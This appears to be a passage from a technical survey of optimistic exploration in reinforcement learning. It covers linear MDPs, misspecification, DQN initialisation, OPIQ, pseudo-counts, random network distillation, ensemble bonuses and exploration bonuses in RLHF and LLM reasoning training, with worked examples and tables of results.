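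Their own algorithm does not use optimism and, like E3, separates exploring from exploiting. It works through the episode step by step, building a small set of policies whose feature vectors span all those the agent can reach. Every reachable vector is then a combination of the vectors in this set, with bounded coefficients, and the agent uses data from these policies to estimate the values of all others. When transitions are deterministic, this takes polynomial time and data, even if rewards and starting states are random. The agent only needs a way to find the best action for given weights, which is easy when there are few actions.

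*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) addresses deterministic environments in which every policy's value function is linear. Nobody previously knew whether efficient computation was possible in this case.

| What is linear in the features | Polynomial number of samples | Polynomial computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Exact updates of linear functions | Yes | With deterministic transitions, or a small fixed number of actions and bounded weights |
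| The values of every policy | Yes | With deterministic transitions |
| Q* and V* | Yes | No, unless NP = RP |
| Q* only, with many actions | No | No |

In July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues still described efficient computation as an open question for linear Bellman completeness with random transitions and many actions.

### When the class excludes the truth

All these guarantees assume that the designer chose the features or the function class correctly. A table always satisfies this assumption because it can represent any Q*. A more restricted class may exclude Q*, and a confidence bound computed within it may then fall below the true value.

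Suppose there is one state with two actions, episodes last one step, and a single feature describes each action. Action a has feature 1 and a reward of 0.5, while action b has feature 0.5 and a reward of 0.8. A linear agent assumes that b is worth half as much as a. Its bonus for b is also half its bonus for a, since β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is proportional to the length of φ. Without the cap at H, the agent's estimate for b is always half its estimate for a, so it never tries b and loses 0.3 of reward in every episode. Increasing β doesn't help, because it raises both estimates in the same proportion.

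GOLF's proof of optimism requires Q* to be one of the candidates. If it isn't, even the highest candidate value may be below V*, and the agent may never visit the states where it could detect the error.

Small errors do limited harm in a linear MDP. Jin, Wang and colleagues suppose that the linear model's rewards, and its transition probabilities in total variation distance, are within ζ of the truth. Their agent uses a larger bonus, whose factor β increases with the number of episodes. They prove that its estimates at the start of an episode are then at least

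Q* − 4H²ζ

For H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, this allows the estimates to be too low by 4, on a scale where no value exceeds 10. The regret bound also gains a term of about ζdH² per episode, which more data can't reduce. With d = 50, the bound is uninformative unless ζ is below about 0.002, ignoring constants and logarithms.

It is not enough for a guarantee that Q* is approximately linear. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Du and colleagues that an agent may still need exponentially many samples in that case. A designer would therefore need to know that the features closely describe the rewards and transitions, and the agent can't verify this for parts of the environment it has never visited.

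## Neural networks: why a high starting value does not last

The linear agents in the previous section have fixed features, so they can calculate how well their data cover a state-action pair they have never tried. A neural network learns its own features, which change as it trains. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-table with a network that takes a state as input and outputs one estimate per action. After each step, gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to bring its estimates closer to the usual Q-learning targets.

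It is easy to make such a network start high. The final layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each output, and the designer can set it to V_max. But every state shares this constant, and training changes it.

### How one state lowers the estimates for all others

Suppose each estimate is the sum of a shared bias b and a weight for the pair itself:

Q(s,a) = b + w(s,a)

This is an ordinary table plus one shared number, b. We start with b = 10 and all weights at zero, so every estimate is 10. A gradient step on a pair adds α times the error to both b and that pair's weight. We set α = ¼ and γ = 0.

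The first state has one action, A, which gives a reward of 0. The second state has two actions, B with a reward of 6 and C with a reward of 8.

| Updates on A | Estimate for A | Estimates for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5.63 |

After a single update on A, the estimate for C is below its true value, although the agent has never been in the second state. Suppose the agent reaches that state after three updates and breaks the tie in favour of B. The estimate for B then rises towards 6 but raises the estimate for C to only 5.81, so the agent takes B forever. With a plain table, the estimate for C would have stayed at 10 until the agent tried it.

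A higher start only delays the problem. If the agent trains to an exact fit on k pairs that all give zero, the estimate for every untried pair is 10/(k + 1), which is 0.1 after 99 pairs. To keep C above 8 for that long, b would have to start above 800.

The effect in a real network is harder to predict. Rashid and colleagues set the final bias of ten networks to 3 and trained them on a few data points. Away from the data, the networks' predictions differed greatly. The designer therefore can't know whether the estimate for an untried pair will be above or below its true value.

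### Ordinary initialisation, replay and missing error bounds

Designers rarely initialise networks with high values. The usual random initialisation gives outputs near zero, which is pessimistic when rewards are never negative. Unintended patterns in the initial values can also determine where an agent goes. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) used a version of RiverSwim in which the state is a number between 0 and 1. Standard networks often start with higher values for larger inputs, which happened to favour swimming towards the large reward. Wahab and colleagues reversed the numbering to remove this advantage.

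DQN also stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. In the example above, replaying one visit to A three times lowers the estimate for C as much as three real visits would. In one experiment by Rashid and colleagues, the agent trained on 64 stored transitions after every real step. Optimism can therefore disappear without new evidence, as it does when a model-based agent plans with high initial Q-values.

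DQN computes its targets with a copy of the network, the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally. If the copy's estimates for untried actions in some state have fallen too low, they also lower the targets for actions that lead to that state. The agent then has less reason to return there and try the untried actions.

Confidence bounds could fix this in a table or a linear MDP, because the agent can compute them from visit counts or fixed features. Nobody has an equivalent for a network that is still training. Wahab and colleagues don't call their own bonus an "upper confidence bound" because it isn't clear that the bonus is a valid bound.

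### OPIQ: optimism outside the network

Rashid and colleagues leave the network pessimistic and add the optimism separately, with the same extra term as in their tabular algorithm. Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-learning (OPIQ) uses

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M

where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried the pair. However the network generalises, an untried pair always gets the full C.

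In tabular Q-learning with bonuses, the first update erases the initial value H, so starting at H is equivalent to starting at zero and adding H to every unvisited pair. With C = H and a large M, the extra term has almost the same effect. For M = 10, it falls to about a thousandth of C after one visit. A neural network can't replace an estimate in one update, so a smaller M works better. For M = 2, the term falls to a quarter of C after one visit and a ninth after two.

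The agent uses Q⁺ to choose actions, so the extra term makes it try new actions in its current state. It uses Q⁺ again to compute targets, where the term raises the value of next states that still have untried actions and so draws the agent back to them. OPIQ also adds a bonus of β/√N to each reward.

The theorem for OPIQ covers episodic tasks with a table of values and exact visit counts. For M ≥ 1, the regret bound is the same as for the algorithm that starts at H. For M between 0 and 1, the bound over T steps has an extra term of H^(1+M)·SA·T^(1−M), because optimism about state-action pairs the agent already knows fades more slowly.

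This result requires the reward bonus. Suppose episodes last one step, C = 1 and M = 2. The left action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the right action always gives 0.25. If left gives 0 on its first trial, its Q⁺ without the reward bonus is 0 + ¼ = 0.25. The Q⁺ of the right action is 0.25 plus a term that shrinks but stays positive, so it always exceeds left's and the agent never takes left again. The agent therefore has at least an even chance of abandoning left, even though left's average reward of 0.5 is twice that of right.

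No theorem covers the deep version of OPIQ, which uses a network, some random actions and approximate counts. In two of the three experiments, a random projection turned each state into a code of 32 or 128 bits, and states with the same code shared a count. Every state looks new if the code is too fine, but if it is too coarse, an untried state-action pair can share the count of one already tried and lose its optimistic value. OPIQ therefore moves the generalisation problem from the network to the counter, where the designer has more control over it.

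### What the OPIQ experiments found

| Task | Reward | Steps per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 100 states | 1 at the far end, 0.001 at the near end | 100,000 | 20 |
| Maze, seen as a 24-by-24 image | 10 at the goal | 1 million | 8 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | Points for keys, doors and treasure | 12.5 million | 4 |

In the chain and the maze, Rashid and colleagues randomised the direction in which each action moved the agent at each state, so that a network couldn't succeed by always giving the same output the highest value. They tried several settings for each method and reported the best.

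On the chain, OPIQ clearly did better than the other methods. A DQN with only the reward bonus couldn't reliably find the far end. It did much better when its final bias was also set to 1, so a high starting value can help in a simple task. In the maze, the same change had very little effect, and only OPIQ and its reduced versions found the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the others, in a quarter of the usual training time.

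Rashid and colleagues also tested OPIQ with parts removed. Without the extra term in the targets, it still found the goal in the maze, though its results were less stable. The DQN with a reward bonus, which differs from that version only in not using Q⁺ to choose actions, never found the goal. Optimism in choosing actions therefore matters most. No variant used the extra term in the targets without also using Q⁺ to choose actions, so the experiments don't show how much the term would achieve there by itself.

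Removing the reward bonus hurt OPIQ in the maze more than removing the optimistic term from the targets. The maze has no noise, so the theory does not explain this difference. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the learning problem easier for the network.

The best settings were also far from those in the theorem. The theorem uses the same C for choosing actions and for targets, and C must be at least the largest possible value. In the maze, where no return exceeds 10, the best C was 100 for choosing actions and 0.01 for targets, so the targets were hardly optimistic.

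### Shifting rewards so that zero is high

Subtracting a constant from every reward makes initial values of zero optimistic, as in the tabular case. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) uses this to avoid having to know the scale of the rewards. The agent divides all rewards by the size of the first non-zero reward it receives, then subtracts 1 − γ at each step. These subtractions total 1 after discounting, so an estimate of zero means expecting one more reward of that size. If an episode ends early, the agent applies the remaining subtractions at once, which removes the incentive to finish quickly.

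This start is only mildly optimistic, and it isn't an admissible initial value in a task where the first reward is small and later ones are large. Machado and colleagues tested it with 28,672 fixed features on two Atari games. It sped up learning in Freeway, but in Private Eye the agent took much longer to learn that some states were bad.

With a deep network, the benefit mostly disappeared. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) tested the shift on five hard Atari games. It helped in Freeway, but in the other four it did about as well as an ordinary DQN. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, the shift failed on the chain at every setting, and the agents ended up with the reward of 0.001.

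Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) had better results in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In their tests on Mountain Car and four small grid worlds, with ten runs per task, subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved DQN's exploration. For γ = 0.99, the subtraction is equivalent to raising all initial values by 50.

The equivalence holds at the start, but the network still generalises. After the shift, a worthless pair has a true value of −50. As the network learns this for the pairs the agent has tried, it may also lower its estimates for untried pairs. When a task ends at the goal, a penalty per step also favours short episodes, which may explain part of the improvement.

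Sun and colleagues give a proposition about combining several shifts, but it assumes unbiased estimates of Q*. A DQN computes its targets from its own estimates, so the proposition describes an idealised learner. Sun and colleagues also concede that no theory guides the choice of the constant.

### Pseudo-counts

Most deep exploration methods before 2020 added the bonus to the reward. This requires a substitute for the visit count, because an agent that sees a game's screen almost never sees the same image twice.

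Bellemare and colleagues derive one from a density model, which assigns a probability to each image and learns from every image it receives. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1) for some count N and total n. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

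If training a density model once more on an image raises the probability it assigns to that image from 2 per cent to 2.97 per cent, the image's pseudo-count is 2. Training again on a familiar image barely changes its probability, so its pseudo-count is high. Training on one image also raises the pseudo-counts of similar images, because the model generalises between them.

The agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the image's pseudo-count, so a new image earned 0.5 and one with a count of 100 earned 0.005. With this bonus, it explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. One run reached 6,600 points, a record in 2016.

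In a table, pseudo-counts can equal real counts, so the guarantee for model-based interval estimation with a bonus carries over. Beyond tables, Bellemare and colleagues proved only that the ratio of pseudo-counts to real counts converges, provided that the model's probabilities and its rate of learning behave well in the long run. The limit can differ from state to state. They were confident that pseudo-counts could support guarantees outside tables, but they didn't prove any.

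*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaces the simple density model with a neural one and points out that the theory requires the model's learning rate to fall over time. A network trained at a constant learning rate does not meet this condition.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) doesn't use a density model. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues take a network with random, fixed parameters and train a second network to predict the first network's output on the images the agent sees. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar images because the second network hasn't trained on anything similar.

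Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the *next* image, which can trap an agent in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. RND's prediction target is not random, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image.

Burda and colleagues trained most agents on nearly two billion frames. The table compares these agents' average final scores with those of PPO, a standard learning method, used without a bonus.

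| Game | RND | PPO | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The scores for Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Gravitar were records at the time, but later methods have beaten them. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) cites Go-Explore, which returns to promising earlier states before exploring further, as an example of how much directed exploration can improve performance on such problems.

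No theorem guarantees that random network distillation (RND) explores efficiently, even for tables. Its error measures how unfamiliar an image is, rather than how wrong a value could be, as a confidence bound does. RND explored slowly in the maze of Rashid and colleagues, where all images look alike. Burda and colleagues found that it handles local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, which block the exit. Using a key earlier brings an immediate reward, so the agent rarely learned to save them.

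Another weakness of RND and pseudo-counts is that the agent receives the bonus only after visiting a state, so nothing keeps the estimate for an untried action high. Sun and colleagues argue that a positive bonus can make this worse. If every intrinsic reward starts near 1 and γ = 0.99, true values rise by about 100 while the network still starts near zero, which makes its initial estimates more pessimistic. In their five tasks, DQN with ordinary RND always did worse than DQN alone. Subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive reversed the result.

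### Ensembles and random value functions

Several networks trained on the same data should agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. In bootstrapped DQN with random priors, each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one. The agent picks one member at the start of an episode and follows it until the episode ends, much as in posterior sampling.

Rashid and colleagues note that the corresponding tabular algorithm has a regret bound that averages over a prior, but the bound doesn't extend to the network version. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes such methods as aiming for a weaker condition, stochastic optimism, which requires only that the highest estimate in a state have some positive probability of being at least V*. To set up the paper's prior, the designer needs to know only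 the maximal reward. But a positive probability alone isn't enough for fast learning. If it were one in a million, the agent would need about a million draws on average to be optimistic once.

Wahab and colleagues turn the disagreement into a bonus that is large before the first visit. Their algorithm, Value Bonuses with Ensemble Errors (VBE), draws a random network f and treats it as the true value function of an imaginary task. The rewards that make this correct are

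f(s,a) − γ · f(s′,a′)

A second network learns values from these rewards the same way the main network learns from real ones. The bonus is the largest gap between the two networks across all members of the ensemble. An untried state-action pair starts with such a gap, and a pair that leads to unfamiliar states keeps its gap longer because errors about the next state enter its targets.

VBE was tested on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must choose "right" every time to reach the goal. Random choice fails there for the same reason as on the chain. In a 50-row version without rewards, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states within 10,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN covered grids of up to 35 rows but not larger ones, and RND failed on every size. When the second network learned f directly instead of through rewards, the bonus shrank too quickly and the agent missed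 many states.

VBE is provably optimistic at the start, with high probability for any given state-action pair, if the designer multiplies the bonus by a large enough factor c. If values can reach 100, the last hidden layer has 512 units, the ensemble has ten members and the permitted failure probability is 10 per cent, c must be about 2,000. The Atari experiments used c = 10 with an ensemble of the same size. Wahab and colleagues know of no theory about how the bonus changes once learning begins, although it always shrank to zero in their experiments.

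VBE's advantage was much smaller on Atari. Over 25 million steps and three runs per game, it consistently beat bootstrapped DQN on six games but was about level with RND, which did slightly better in Pitfall. None of the methods did well in Private Eye. As of 2026, a bonus can solve a 50-row DeepSea, but success there is weak evidence of how a method will rank on games.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues found three reasons why ensembles are unreliable. First, members can agree where they have no data. Ten networks trained on two clusters of points gave nearly the same predictions between the clusters. Second, the fixed random networks add noise to the targets. Wahab and colleagues point out that scaling these networks by c multiplies the variance of this noise by c², so a tenfold increase in optimism makes the variance a hundred times larger. Third, the bonus changes throughout training, and networks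 gradually lose the ability to adapt. In one maze, a growing share of the network's units became inactive and the agent stopped reaching new places.

Their algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses each problem. It uses random functions whose disagreement grows with distance from the data, learns rewards and uncertainty separately, and regularly moves some parameters partway back towards random values. With five runs per task, it covered more states than RND, bootstrapped ensembles and a model-based method in a spiral maze and a simulated running task, and matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also earned the most reward in two robot-control tasks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues say they have no guarantee for either the uncertainty estimates or the exploration.

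A method's analysis and implementation sometimes differ in a single setting. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate optimistic network for each agent. Its analysis sets one weight in the training loss to zero, but its implementation uses a nonzero value because the targets come from networks and contain errors.

### Optimism in training language models

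In reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt is usually the state and the whole response is a single action. Trainers can return to any prompt as often as they like, so traps are not a problem. The difficulty is the enormous number of possible responses.

Optimism can be used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's choices between responses and trains a model to maximise it. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually its earlier version. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an optimistic bonus to the fitted reward. In each round, the algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward to all comparisons so far, adds the bonus, and switches to the best policy for the resulting reward. The analysis assumes that the algorithm finds this policy exactly,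 but gradient training of a large model only approximates it.

Practical versions replace the confidence bound with a term that is easier to optimise, but this term can discourage exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier bonuses can push the policy towards the reference model, because they contain the same penalty for moving away from it. They then favour responses that the reference model already gives often. The paper proposes a bonus that provably satisfies the optimism principle. The proof concerns the form of the objective, so it gives no bound on the number of mistakes a model makes in training.

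Counting is easier when a problem has a short final answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how often the model has given each answer a to a question x, and adds a multiple of

min(1, √(1/N(x,a)))

to the training signal. Thousands of different chains of reasoning may lead to the same few answers, so the counts do rise, as they would in a small table. An answer that the model has given 100 times earns a bonus of 0.1. To stop the model from collecting the bonus by simply writing unusual answers, the method applies the update only to the reasoning and not to the answer itself.

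*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) justifies counting by citing a theorem about single-state problems with a fixed list of actions. In these problems, regret grows only logarithmically in t if an action tried n times in t steps gets a bonus of √(2 ln t/n). The ln t factor makes an action's bonus grow while the action goes untried. The paper's answer-counting bonus has no ln t factor, and it acts through gradient updates to parameters that all questions share, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

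*LAD* (2026) notes that many optimistic methods for language models need computationally demanding uncertainty estimates or additional models. It instead trains the language model to match a distribution over responses, which keeps its output varied without an exploration bonus.

Answer counts stay outside the network, like the counts in OPIQ, so training can't erase them. But OPIQ uses its counts to choose the next action, while a language model samples its answers from its probabilities and receives the bonus afterwards. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the correct answer, it needs a million samples on average before the bonus for that answer has any effect.
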